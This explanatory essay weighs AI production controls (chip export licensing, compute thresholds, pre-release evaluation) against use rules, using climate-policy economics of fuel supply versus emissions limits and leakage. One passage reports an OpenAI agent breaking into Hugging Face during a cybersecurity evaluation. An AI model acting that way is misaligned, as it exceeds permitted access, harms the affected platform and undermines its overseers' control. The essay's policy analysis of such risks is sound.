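# Should AI risk policy constrain the production of models or their use?

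## What is the difference between limiting how AI models are made and limiting how they are used?

To reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, governments can regulate how companies make AI models or how people use them. Rules on making models include limits on who may buy advanced chips and tests that a model must pass before release. Rules on use include laws against fraud and duties on companies whose software ranks job applicants. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both.

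The choice arises because the leading models are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks. One model can summarise a contract, write a computer program and draft a blackmail letter. Its maker cannot know which of these a given customer will want, and a regulator who withholds the model to prevent blackmail also prevents the other two uses.

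Economists call harm to people outside an activity an externality when the activity's price doesn't reflect it. When criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, neither the price of the chips nor the price of the model subscription reflects the harm to patients. A government can try to reduce that harm by regulating how models are made or how they are used. A production control limits or sets conditions on making or releasing AI models, or on access to the chips and computing power needed to make them. A use rule applies to what a person or firm does with a model. The firm that trains a general-purpose model is its developer. A firm or person that adapts the model or puts it to a particular use is a deployer, and one company can be both.

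### One model, from chip factory to user

The AI supply chain begins with chips. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip for AI work, a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan fabricates it, and another firm may package and test it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already has a rule for this step. It set out checks for fabricators and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in January 2025, and tightened them in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The factory can overcome that presumption, but it now has fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer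 or its parent company is headquartered.

Thousands of such chips go into a data centre, which supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Together they provide computing power, or compute. Analysts measure the compute in a stock of hardware by the number of chips, and the compute in a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A developer can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of compute to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster, "large" means more than 12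 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip power, added up across one data centre or several linked ones.

The developer trains the model in a data centre. During the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the model to reduce its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training then adapts the model to particular kinds of work. Lawmakers can regulate training by setting a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under a law. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must give notice once a model meets, or is reasonably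 expected to meet, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and incident reporting among the other duties for this class of model. Every developer of a general-purpose model, whether above or below the threshold, must also document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

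Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that record how strongly each connection in the network counts. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts weights with chips, which a holder can keep from others and whose capacity two users cannot share at the same time. Because files can be copied at almost no cost, rules for stored weights aim mainly to prevent theft. One such rule in the AI Act, reproduced in *Article 55* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of the most capable models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. US officials also wrote an export control on weights in January 2025, but they never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

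The developer next decides whether and how to release the model. In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests to them. In an open-weight release, anybody can download, copy and run the weights. A host can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall open weights, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models more easily. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them before first placing them on the market, which includes deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The Commission gained the power to enforce such duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the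 developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A deployer then turns the model into a product, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. To do this, it might train the model further on its own records or connect it to other software. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. It qualifies because of what recruiters do with it, even if the model took little compute to train. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). For now, European officials can keep a powerful new model off the market but cannot enforce the Act's high-risk rules on CV-sorting software.

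The end user comes last, and may be a recruiter reading a ranked list or a swindler who wants a persuasive email. Ordinary criminal law covers the swindler. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already illegal, whether or not the offender used a model. The EU also bans nine AI practices outright, including social scoring. "Nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, join the list in December 2026.

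Any of these steps can be an enforcement point, where officials check compliance and penalties apply. The enforcement point can be separate from the place where the feared activity happens. For example, US officials who worry about Chinese companies training models put the legal duty on chip exporters and on the owners of data centres in third countries. Wherever a rule is enforced, some of the activity may move out of reach. Leakage is the share of a restriction's direct effect that is offset by growth in the same activity elsewhere. If a rule stops 100 large training runs in one country, and developers abroad carry out 30 more as a result, leakage is 30%.

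Making and using models overlap in places. The same chips train models and run them, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that running them already took up most AI compute, so a limit on chips restricts use as well. The American rule on remote access also contains an exemption based on use, which lets data centres keep supplying compute for the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies without the new licence. A customer's use of one model can also be a step in making another, because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This technique, known as distillation, passes on part of the older model's ability.

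Rules on releasing models fall between the two approaches. A test before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training and too early to address any particular use. But these rules belong with limits on production, because they bind the developer, they apply to the model as a whole, and if officials refuse permission, neither honest nor dishonest users get the model.

### The parallel with fossil fuels

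Climate policy has long faced the same choice. A government can limit or tax fuel upstream, at the mines and wells where companies take carbon out of the ground, or emissions downstream, at the chimneys and exhaust pipes where carbon enters the air. Upstream rules typically cover more of the emissions through fewer firms, according to *Coverage*, a guide from the American research institute Resources for the Future. In *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, the economist Mansur (2012) counted 150 refineries, about 390 major wholesale terminals, some 105,000 filling stations and over 244 million registered vehicles in the United States. AI also has few leading developers and many users. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, while Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems by the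 end of 2025. Mansur also cautions that "upstream" and "downstream" are relative. In electricity markets, a rule on power stations is called upstream regulation, even though they are the actual polluters, because the alternative is a rule on the retailers who buy their power.

### Where the harms arise

Every stage of the motor-fuel chain releases some carbon dioxide, but the vast majority comes from the car. AI harms have no single main source. The European law reproduced by Mishcon de Reya tells developers to look for risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Dividing the harms further helps in choosing between production controls and use rules.

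Some risks arise while a developer is still making or testing a model. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model set up to act on its own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) notes that the break-in came days before the EU's new powers took effect. It happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule for deployers or customers would not have applied to anyone involved. Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues had warned that a model used only inside the company developing it might be more dangerous than a released one if security was poor, since it could more easily reach private code and its own weights.

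The most familiar group of risks is deliberate misuse, in which Bengio and colleagues include scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The evidence is uneven. Cases of fraud are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. For biological weapons, the sign of danger is that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons.

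Careless ordinary use causes unintended harm, such as when someone relies on a model's invented fact or faulty code without checking it. A CV sorter may also put some applicants at an unfair disadvantage. They may never be able to show this because, as the European Commission observes, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

A last group of harms comes from the combined effect of many uses, each harmless or even useful. A publisher can lawfully replace one junior writer with a model, but if thousands of employers do the same, a generation may lose the entry-level jobs that lead into a trade. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They call such harms "systemic risks", a term the AI Act uses instead for large-scale harm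 from the most capable models.

A single incident can belong to more than one group. If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model and use it to attack a bank, the harm results from both poor security at the developer and deliberate misuse, and a government could have acted to prevent either.

### The two camps

Supporters of rules on use and supporters of rules on models both claim to favour innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise their arguments in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of rules on use say that developers remain free to experiment without obtaining licences or meeting numerous technical standards. Supporters of rules on models say that only a few developers have to comply, while everyone else can use the technology as they see fit, so it spreads faster.

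Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI as whole businesses, rather than regulating models or their uses. They argue that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, citing the EU AI Act and several bills in American states. Such rules also affect developers, because customers who face expensive compliance adopt less AI. They consider rules on models poorly targeted because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, so a threshold based on training compute may soon be out of date.

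*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues for use rules with fewer reservations. Perault argues that no single law governs how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. Legislators likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people accountable for what they did with them. The law also punishes people who injure others with hammers without regulating how hammers are made. On this view, most of the conduct that people fear from AI is already illegal, and governments would do better to train prosecutors and help agencies share information than to write rules about the mathematics of models. Perault also raises a concern about competition, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance, which start-ups cannot match.

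The essay appeared on the website of a16z, an investment firm, and lighter rules for young AI developers would suit a technology investor. That is a reason to check the essay's argument about start-ups against other evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The other side has interests too, because several of Sastry and Heim's co-authors worked at OpenAI.

Sastry and colleagues accept that any regime for frontier AI will include rules on deployment, but they doubt that such rules can be enough for the most severe risks. Officials cannot reliably find every copy of a model, because a copy runs on relatively little compute and may be in the hands of criminals or a hostile state. Even limited use can also cause great damage. One person with one copy might design a dangerous pathogen and share the design widely, and a prosecution afterwards would do little to repair the harm. They draw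 a comparison with nuclear materials and with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments regulate the production of certain chemicals and their precursors because the consequences of misuse or accident are so severe.

Supporters of limiting use and supporters of limiting production disagree to a fair degree because they have different harms in mind. Perault's examples are fraud, civil rights violations and the sharing of intimate images, all of which have identifiable victims and offenders whom a court can punish. Supporters of limiting production give the examples of pathogens and computer viruses that spread by themselves.

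## What did climate economists learn from comparing limits on fuel supply with limits on emissions?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source. Climate economists could therefore set aside the argument about which harms matter most and focus on how much of one country's cut in fuel extraction or fuel use remains after the rest of the world reacts.

Climate economists call limits on fuel extraction "supply-side" policies. "Demand-side" policies include fuel taxes, efficiency standards for cars and caps on emissions. A barrel of oil releases about the same amount of carbon wherever somebody burns it, so these economists model a cap on emissions from oil as a cap on oil use.

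### One regulator for the whole world

Suppose a single authority governed every country and wanted to cut the world's oil use from 100 million barrels a day to 90 million. It could cap the amount that wells produce, or cap the amount that drivers, airlines and factories buy. People burn nearly all the oil that companies extract, so either cap would have the same effect on the climate. Buyers would also pay the same price, because they would be competing for 90 million barrels either way. *Efficient Climate Policy in the Presence of Free Riders* (Hoel, 1994) states the general result that limits on supply and limits on demand have identical economic consequences if all countries take part.

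Limits on fuel supply and limits on emissions can still differ in who collects the money. If buyers will pay $80 for the last barrel allowed under the limit, and that barrel costs $50 to produce, a tax at the well gives the $30 difference to the governments of oil-producing countries, while a tax at the pump gives it to the governments of oil-consuming countries. A world authority could divide the money as it liked, but separate governments care a good deal about which of them gets it.

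### One country acting alone

The world has never had such an authority. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, notes that only 37 countries accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. When only some countries act, limits on supply raise the world price of oil, so foreign producers pump more, while limits on emissions lower the price, so foreign consumers burn more. Under both policies, this foreign response offsets some of the reduction, a problem known as leakage. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, observes that critics regularly raise leakage as an objection to limits on drilling, while researchers studying fuel economy standards typically ignore it.

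The amount of leakage depends on four numbers. When the oil price rises by one dollar, producers worldwide supply S more oil and consumers worldwide use D less. Foreign producers account for S_f of the increase in supply, and foreign consumers account for D_f of the reduction in use.

Say the home country cuts its output by q barrels and holds it there. The price rises by some amount Δp. Foreign producers add S_f × Δp barrels, and consumers at home and abroad give up D × Δp. The price stops rising when the two responses together fill the gap of q barrels, which happens at Δp = q / (S_f + D). By then foreign producers have replaced S_f × q / (S_f + D) barrels. Dividing by q gives the share of the cut that leaks:

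Leakage from a supply cut = S_f / (S_f + D)

A cut in home consumption works in reverse. The price falls, foreign consumers use more, and producers at home and abroad pump less:

Leakage from a demand cut = D_f / (D_f + S)

Suppose a one-dollar rise in the oil price leads producers to pump 700,000 more barrels a day, 600,000 of them abroad, and consumers to use 400,000 fewer, 300,000 of them abroad. If the home country cuts production by 1 million barrels a day, the price rises by one dollar, at which point foreign producers replace 600,000 barrels and consumers give up the other 400,000. Leakage is therefore 60%. If the country instead cuts consumption by 1 million barrels a day, the price falls by one dollar and foreign consumers use 300,000 more, so leakage is 30%. If it does both, supply and demand fall by the same amount and the price doesn't change. Foreign producers and consumers then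 have no reason to change how much they pump or use, so there is no leakage.

| Home policy (million barrels a day) | Change in price | Foreign production | Foreign consumption | World oil use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1.0 less | +$1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Burn 1.0 less | −$1 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Both | none | none | none | −1.0 |

The supply cut does worse in this example because producers respond more to price than consumers do. If consumers responded more, the demand cut would do worse. Limits on supply work best where rival producers can't easily expand output and buyers can easily switch to something else.

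The formulas also depend on which home producers and consumers can react. If the government retires one oilfield but lets other home producers expand, S takes the place of S_f in the first formula, and producers at home and abroad make up 64% of the lost oil. If it fixes both home production and home consumption, as Harstad assumes, only foreigners can react, and the two leakage rates are S_f / (S_f + D_f) and D_f / (S_f + D_f). These always add up to 100%, and in the example they are 67% and 33%.

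Prest argues for pairing policies that cut fuel supply with policies that cut demand, because equal cuts to both cause no leakage. One example is ending new oil and gas leases on US federal land and waters while setting fuel economy standards for cars. The two policies must cut the same number of barrels, or the price will change and some leakage will return.

Prest describes the combination as a synergy, but in the example it doesn't save extra barrels. Applied separately, the two policies save 0.4 and 0.7 million barrels, or 1.1 million in all. Together they save 1 million, and the country gives up a million barrels of sales and a million barrels of use. The benefit of combining them is that the price holds steady and the outcome is more certain, because the predicted saving no longer depends on an estimate of how foreigners will respond.

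### Dividing the work between producers and consumers

Equal cuts are simple but usually not the cheapest choice. Hoel worked out the best mix for a group of countries that cooperate while the rest pursue their own interests, and found that acting on supply or demand alone is generally worse than acting on both. Harstad restates Hoel's taxes in terms of leakage. Leaving gains from trade aside, the group should tax both consumption and production, with the two taxes adding up to the damage from one more unit of carbon. Consumption's share is S_f / (S_f + D_f), which is also the leakage rate of a supply cut when both home quantities are fixed, so the more a supply cut would leak, the more of the tax should fall on consumption. If a barrel does $90 of damage, the tax in the example is $60 on burning it and $30 on extracting it. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) explain in terms of prices that a combined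 tax makes the two leakages counteract each other, and that taxing supply allows a lower tax on demand.

Countries also care about the price they pay or receive for fuel. An importer gains when oil is cheap, so it has a selfish reason to lower the price by taxing consumption and subsidising its own wells. An exporter has the opposite incentives. Hoel shows that if the cooperating countries suffer little from climate change, this motive can outweigh their concern about the damage, and their best policy may include a subsidy to production or to consumption. If they suffer enough damage, their best policy is to tax both. Hoel also concludes that the group should pay outsiders to adopt the same taxes, which would bring the world closer to the outcome a single regulator would choose.

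Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, calculated the mix of limits on fuel supply and emissions for Norway, which produces around 2% of the world's oil and consumes less than 0.3%. They assumed that a 10% rise in the oil price eventually cuts world oil demand by about 5% and raises output outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel, by about 5%. In their main case, OPEC acts as a single seller that maximises its income. They also accounted for switching between oil, coal and gas, and for emissions from extraction.

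On these assumptions, supply cuts leak much more. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway keeps in the ground by extracting less oil lowers world emissions by about 0.35 tonnes, compared with about 0.68 tonnes for each tonne it avoids by burning less oil. Leakage alone would therefore favour cutting demand, but Fæhn and colleagues also compared the cost of cutting each tonne. Using less oil in Norway required expensive changes, mostly in transport, while ageing oilfields earn little per barrel. Data from nine fields in or near decline suggested that closing the least profitable production would even save money.

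To cut world emissions by 5 million tonnes at the lowest cost, Norway should get about two-thirds of the reduction by pumping less oil and one-third by burning less fuel. Relying on consumption alone would more than double the cost. The version published in 2017 gives the same split. Because of leakage, on the paper's figures, Norway would have to leave oil containing roughly 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the ground, about 3% of its 2012 output, to cut world emissions by a little over 3 million tonnes.

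The two-thirds figure is specific to Norway and shouldn't be generalized far. A country that imports all its oil, for example, has no production to cut. The figure is based on an oil price of $84.50 a barrel, on costs from 2009 to 2011, and on a country with many marginal wells and few cheap ways to use less oil. Fæhn and colleagues also left out any gain to Norway from a higher oil price, because they judged it too small to matter for a minor producer.

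### Buying foreign deposits

Hoel took foreign producers' responses as given. Harstad asked what happens if a coalition of countries can change those responses by buying foreign deposits and leaving the fuel in the ground.

Suppose oil sells for $80 a barrel and a foreign deposit costs $78 a barrel to extract, so its owner would make $2 a barrel. If the coalition puts the climate damage at $40 a barrel, both sides gain if it buys the deposit for anything between $2 and $40 a barrel. Buying such deposits also prevents leakage, because these barely profitable deposits are the ones foreign producers turn to when the price rises. Once the coalition owns them, a slightly higher price brings out no more foreign oil, so S_f and S_f / (S_f + D) both fall to zero. The coalition can then cut its own supply without leakage and has no need to regulate consumption. Harstad proves that when the market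 for deposits has cleared, the outcome is the one a world regulator would have chosen.

The proof assumes that countries make every sale that would benefit both sides, that the coalition acts as one player, and that everyone knows what each deposit costs to extract. Harstad argues that such a market in deposits is more plausible than it sounds. Nobody has settled who owns the right to pollute the air, but a coal seam stays in one place and usually belongs to a state, and governments already sell extraction rights to foreign companies. Paying for conservation also has precedents. In 1987, Conservation International and a private foundation paid $100,000 for Bolivian foreign debt with a face value of $650,000, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres.

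Fæhn and colleagues call the result promising but leave it out of their calculation, because buyers and sellers may hold different information, contracts may be incomplete and bargaining may fail. An owner who knows the true costs could sell the coalition a deposit that nobody would ever have opened, and a later government could reopen one that its predecessor had sold. Harstad adds that selling a deposit raises the world price slightly, so a country that imports fuel may refuse to sell even a poor deposit. Some purchases would also be expensive. If each barrel causes $40 of damage, the coalition should also buy a deposit that costs $45 a barrel to extract, and its owner would want at least $35 a barrel.

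### Restrictions that owners see coming

The calculations so far ignore timing, but an oil company can choose when to sell as well as how much. In *Public policies against global warming*, Sinn (2008) made this choice of timing central to an attack on the Kyoto countries' policies, all of which targeted demand for fuel. Sinn argued that if fuel owners don't reduce extraction, saving fuel in some countries lowers the price until others burn it. This is an extreme case of the demand formula, in which S is zero and leakage is therefore D_f / D_f, or 100%.

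Sinn's better-known claim is that demand policies can make matters worse. Suppose an oil owner can make $40 on a barrel today or $42 next year. At 5% interest, the two are worth the same. If a government announces a carbon tax that will take $4 off next year's profit, the owner does better to sell today. When many owners do the same, the current price falls and people burn more oil this year. Sinn named this the green paradox. An expected restriction makes producers or buyers act before it takes effect.

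The problem arises when resource owners expect a policy to tighten. Sinn (2007) therefore preferred a carbon tax that stays constant per unit, and taxes on owners' capital income, which make leaving oil in the ground more attractive relative to selling it and banking the money.

The paradox is strongest in a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931, in which owners of a fixed stock choose the most profitable time to sell it and eventually extract all of it. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) consider the evidence for this model weak and point out that cheap alternatives may leave some fuel in the ground for good. Fæhn and colleagues cite work by the economist Anthony Venables in which the expectation of lower prices speeds up production from existing fields but delays the opening of new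 ones, and the two effects offset each other. If Hotelling's model were right, the case for supply limits would be stronger, because foreign owners would eventually extract their whole stock at any price. The higher price caused by a supply cut could change only when they extracted it, so long-run leakage would be zero.

An announced cut in supply can also delay emissions abroad, whereas an announced tax on consumption can bring them forward. *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* (Hagem and Storrøsten, 2019) finds that if a coalition credibly promises to produce less in future, foreign owners hold some oil back because they expect higher prices later. The paper assumes that the coalition can perfectly control its own production in the meantime. Otherwise, its oil companies would have good reason to pump more before the limit took effect.

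### How much leaks from the oil market

Leakage can't be observed directly, because no one can trace which producers elsewhere pump more when a well closes in New Mexico. Prest and colleagues therefore estimated it from studies of how people respond to prices. On average, a 10% price rise lowers oil consumption by 3.3% in the long run (21 estimates) and raises production by 4.2% (nine estimates). They applied these averages to the retirement of one field, with all other producers free to respond, which gives leakage of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. The same averages imply that 44% of each barrel that drivers save leaks, which supports Prest's complaint that the two policies are treated unevenly.

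They then ran 1.53 million simulations, combining values drawn from the published estimates with data on 586 oil and gas fields. Leakage averaged about 57%, and their central estimates put the net saving at 40–50% of the emissions from each barrel withdrawn. Emissions fell in almost 99% of the simulations. The saving also depends on which oil a government withdraws. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life, compared with an average of 520, so replacing part of it with ordinary oil cuts emissions further.

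Those figures describe the long run. Over a few months, consumers barely react to prices, so D is small and a change in supply mostly changes the price. The *Resources* article *Partners, Not Rivals* uses this to explain why releasing a million barrels a day from the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 2022 was unlikely to change global emissions much.

Estimates of leakage from national limits on emissions are often lower. Harstad reports that most fall between 5% and 25%, with higher figures for small coalitions, ambitious policies and long periods. One study that modeled firms entering and leaving the market found leakage of up to 130%, which would mean the policy raised world emissions.

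In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues studied 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, using data that cover about 98% of world output. Many large companies work in several countries, so the researchers could compare how the same company behaved where taxes had changed and where they had not. A tax increase of one percentage point cut spending on exploration by 2.6%, and companies later discovered less oil. Existing conventional wells kept producing as before, but production from shale and other unconventional deposits fell.

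Ahlvik and colleagues found no sign that companies responded by moving their exploration to other countries. Leakage can still arise through the world price, an effect they had to model. In their model, a worldwide surcharge of 20 percentage points on oil production lowers annual emissions from oil by 5–7% in the first five years and by 9–20% in the medium term. If only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopt it, production elsewhere offsets 16–37% of their reduction over the first few years and 47–73% in the medium term. The offset grows because foreign companies need time to find and develop new fields.

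Ahlvik and colleagues caution that their model leaves out natural gas, strategic behaviour by producers and the gradual exhaustion of cheap oil, and that companies may have expected some of the tax changes to be temporary. Their finding on exploration also creates a difficulty for Harstad's plan, because his basic model has a fixed stock of known deposits. If a higher price leads companies to look for more, the coalition may have to keep buying deposits.

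Governments already restrict oil supply more than most of them intend to. Over sixty countries tax oil production to raise revenue, and Ahlvik and colleagues calculate that these taxes work like an average carbon price of $32 a tonne. In 2022, governments charged an average of $3.10 a tonne on emissions, including unpriced emissions in the average.

### Objections, and the problem of holding a treaty together

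A limit on fuel supply reduces fuel use only by raising the price. Slow Boring's *The case against restricting domestic fossil fuel supply* accuses campaigners of evading this by saying that blocking production reduces emissions when energy is cheap, then denying that it affects prices when energy is expensive. These claims conflict because a limit that doesn't raise the price gives nobody a reason to use less. The criticism is sound for a supply limit on its own. A matching cut in demand can keep the world price steady, but the fuel tax or efficiency standard used to cut demand then puts the burden directly on domestic consumers.

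Higher prices also move money between countries. In the OECD-only case that Ahlvik and colleagues modelled, consumers and OECD producers lose, while producers outside the OECD gain. In *Strengthening the Paris Agreement by supply side climate policies*, Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues expect resistance from countries that import fuel and from firms that depend on it. They conclude that governments should use both approaches, because each puts its costs on different groups.

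A coalition of oil suppliers may also fail to keep its promises. Harstad and Holtsmark (2023) argue that such a coalition could help the climate mainly by speeding up renewable energy, since investors who expect oil to be scarce have a reason to build alternatives. But the best policy for the coalition to announce may not be the best one for it to follow later, and this can lead it to slow renewables down instead. In some cases the coalition raises emissions. They suggest that spending less on oil exploration would partly solve the problem.

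Most of this work assumes the coalition's membership is fixed and examines how outsiders will react. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad, 2026) lets members leave. No world government can force a country to stay in a climate treaty, so the treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to defecting. With full cooperation, limits on supply and limits on demand are perfect substitutes, as they were for the single regulator. Asheim and Harstad find that when countries are tempted to free-ride, the two become complements, meaning each works better alongside the other.

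A country gains less from leaving a climate treaty if the treaty limits both the production and the consumption of fuel. If a treaty limits only consumption, its members' cuts make fuel cheap, and a country that leaves can buy as much of it as it wants. The more the members cut, the more tempting it is to leave. If a treaty limits only production, its members' cuts raise the price, and a country with oil can leave and sell at that higher price. Limiting both moves the price less, so the treaty can set stricter limits before any member would rather leave. Asheim and Harstad find that this holds even when all countries are alike, and that differences between countries strengthen the effect.

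## When does limiting production cost more than limiting harmful use?

Coal of a given grade, like oil, releases nearly the same amount of carbon per tonne wherever it is burned. A charge at the mine therefore makes each buyer pay in proportion to the harm they will cause, and nobody at the mine has to find out who the buyer is.

The harm done by an hour of computing on AI chips depends on how it is used. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' notes, and a gang might use it to write fraudulent emails. A charge on the chips costs the hospital as much as the gang. Economists have a simple way to calculate how much this matters, based on how widely the harm varies between uses.

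### The cost of one charge for every use

Suppose people put AI to 100 different uses and buy it in units, such as an hour of chip time. In each use, they buy 10 units if the price equals the cost of production, and one fewer for every dollar added to the price. The first unit is worth almost $10 more than it cost to produce, and the tenth is worth barely more than its cost. Ninety-nine of the uses harm nobody, but in the remaining one, each unit does $10 of harm to other people.

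If the government does nothing, the harmful users buy 10 units, gain $50 and do $100 of harm, so society is $50 worse off than if they had bought none. The ideal policy charges them $10 a unit, which stops them, and charges everyone else nothing.

For the general case, write h_i for the harm per unit in use i, and t for the charge. If t is lower than h_i, people buy b × (h_i − t) units too many. The most valuable of those units is worth about its full cost, harm included, so it causes almost no loss. The least valuable is worth h_i − t less than its full cost. The average loss per unit is half of that, which gives:

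Loss in use i = ½ · b · (h_i − t)²

If t is higher than h_i, people go without units that were worth more than their full cost, and the same formula gives the loss. Over all uses, a uniform charge therefore loses this much compared with charging each use its own harm:

Total loss = ½ · b · Σ(h_i − t)²

The best uniform charge equals the average harm, which in the example is $10 divided by 100 uses, or 10 cents. This charge hardly discourages the harmful users, who still cause a loss of $49.00, and it adds a loss of 50 cents across the other 99 uses. The total loss is $49.50, so the charge achieves only 1% of the ideal policy's gain. A charge above 20 cents does more damage than doing nothing. A $10 charge would stop the harmful use, but it would cause a loss of $4,950 by stopping the other 99 as well.

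Suppose the government doesn't restrict AI but punishes the harmful use, and catches few offenders. If the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size comes to $3 a unit, or 30% of the harm, the loss falls to ½ × 7², or $24.50. This badly enforced rule recovers 51% of the possible gain.

| Policy | Charge on the harmful use | Charge on each harmless use | Loss | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
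| None | $0 | $0 | $50.00 | 0% |
| Best uniform charge | $0.10 | $0.10 | $49.50 | 1% |
| Use rule, penalty at 30% of harm | $3 | $0 | $24.50 | 51% |
| Ideal | $10 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

An expected penalty of only five cents a unit would match the best uniform charge. But the example favours use rules, because it assumes that enforcement is free and never penalises harmless users. If harmless users come to expect wrongful fines averaging 71 cents a unit, the use rule does no better than the uniform charge. Paperwork is worse than a fine of the same size, because a government can return the money from a fine or a tax but not the hours a recruiter spends filling in forms. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use rules place this kind of burden on ordinary customers.

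Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, derive the formula for any harmful product that a government has to tax by an imperfect measure. They assume that the harm per unit is fixed, that demand follows a straight line, and that products with similar errors in their tax aren't unusually close substitutes. Under those conditions, the best tax follows the line of best fit between the harm and whatever the government can measure. The share of the variation in harm that this line explains equals the share of the possible gain over a uniform tax that the policy achieves.

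Jacobsen and colleagues' study of cars shows that climate policy has this problem too when it regulates machines instead of fuel. American fuel economy standards depend on how much petrol a car uses per mile, but its lifetime emissions also depend on how many miles people drive it, which varies a good deal between car models. Standards that ignore this variation recover only about a quarter to a third of the gain. A rough measure can still work well if its errors are small. The researchers found that rules using an older, less accurate laboratory test of fuel economy would achieve over 95% of the gain.

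For AI models, the obvious measure is the compute used in training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as relatively easy to measure but "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and advises against using it directly in high-stakes decisions. A perfect measure of a model's abilities would let the government charge more for a model that can write computer viruses than for one that can't, but the charge wouldn't distinguish between a hospital and a gang using the same model.

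### When the harm doesn't depend on the customer

If all 100 uses did $10 of harm per unit, a uniform charge would do better than the use rule. A charge of $10 would match the harm in every use and recover the full gain, while the use rule would still recover only 51% and officials would have to enforce it in 100 places. If some uses do $10 of harm and the rest do none, the best uniform charge recovers a share of the gain equal to the share of uses that are harmful. It therefore does better than the badly enforced use rule once more than 51 of the 100 uses are harmful.

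Few people think that most uses of general-purpose AI are harmful, but some kinds of harm come with nearly every use. A chip working at full capacity draws about the same electricity whether it is serving a hospital or a criminal gang. A charge at the data centre therefore closely tracks the strain on the local grid, much like a charge on coal at the mine tracks the harm from burning it.

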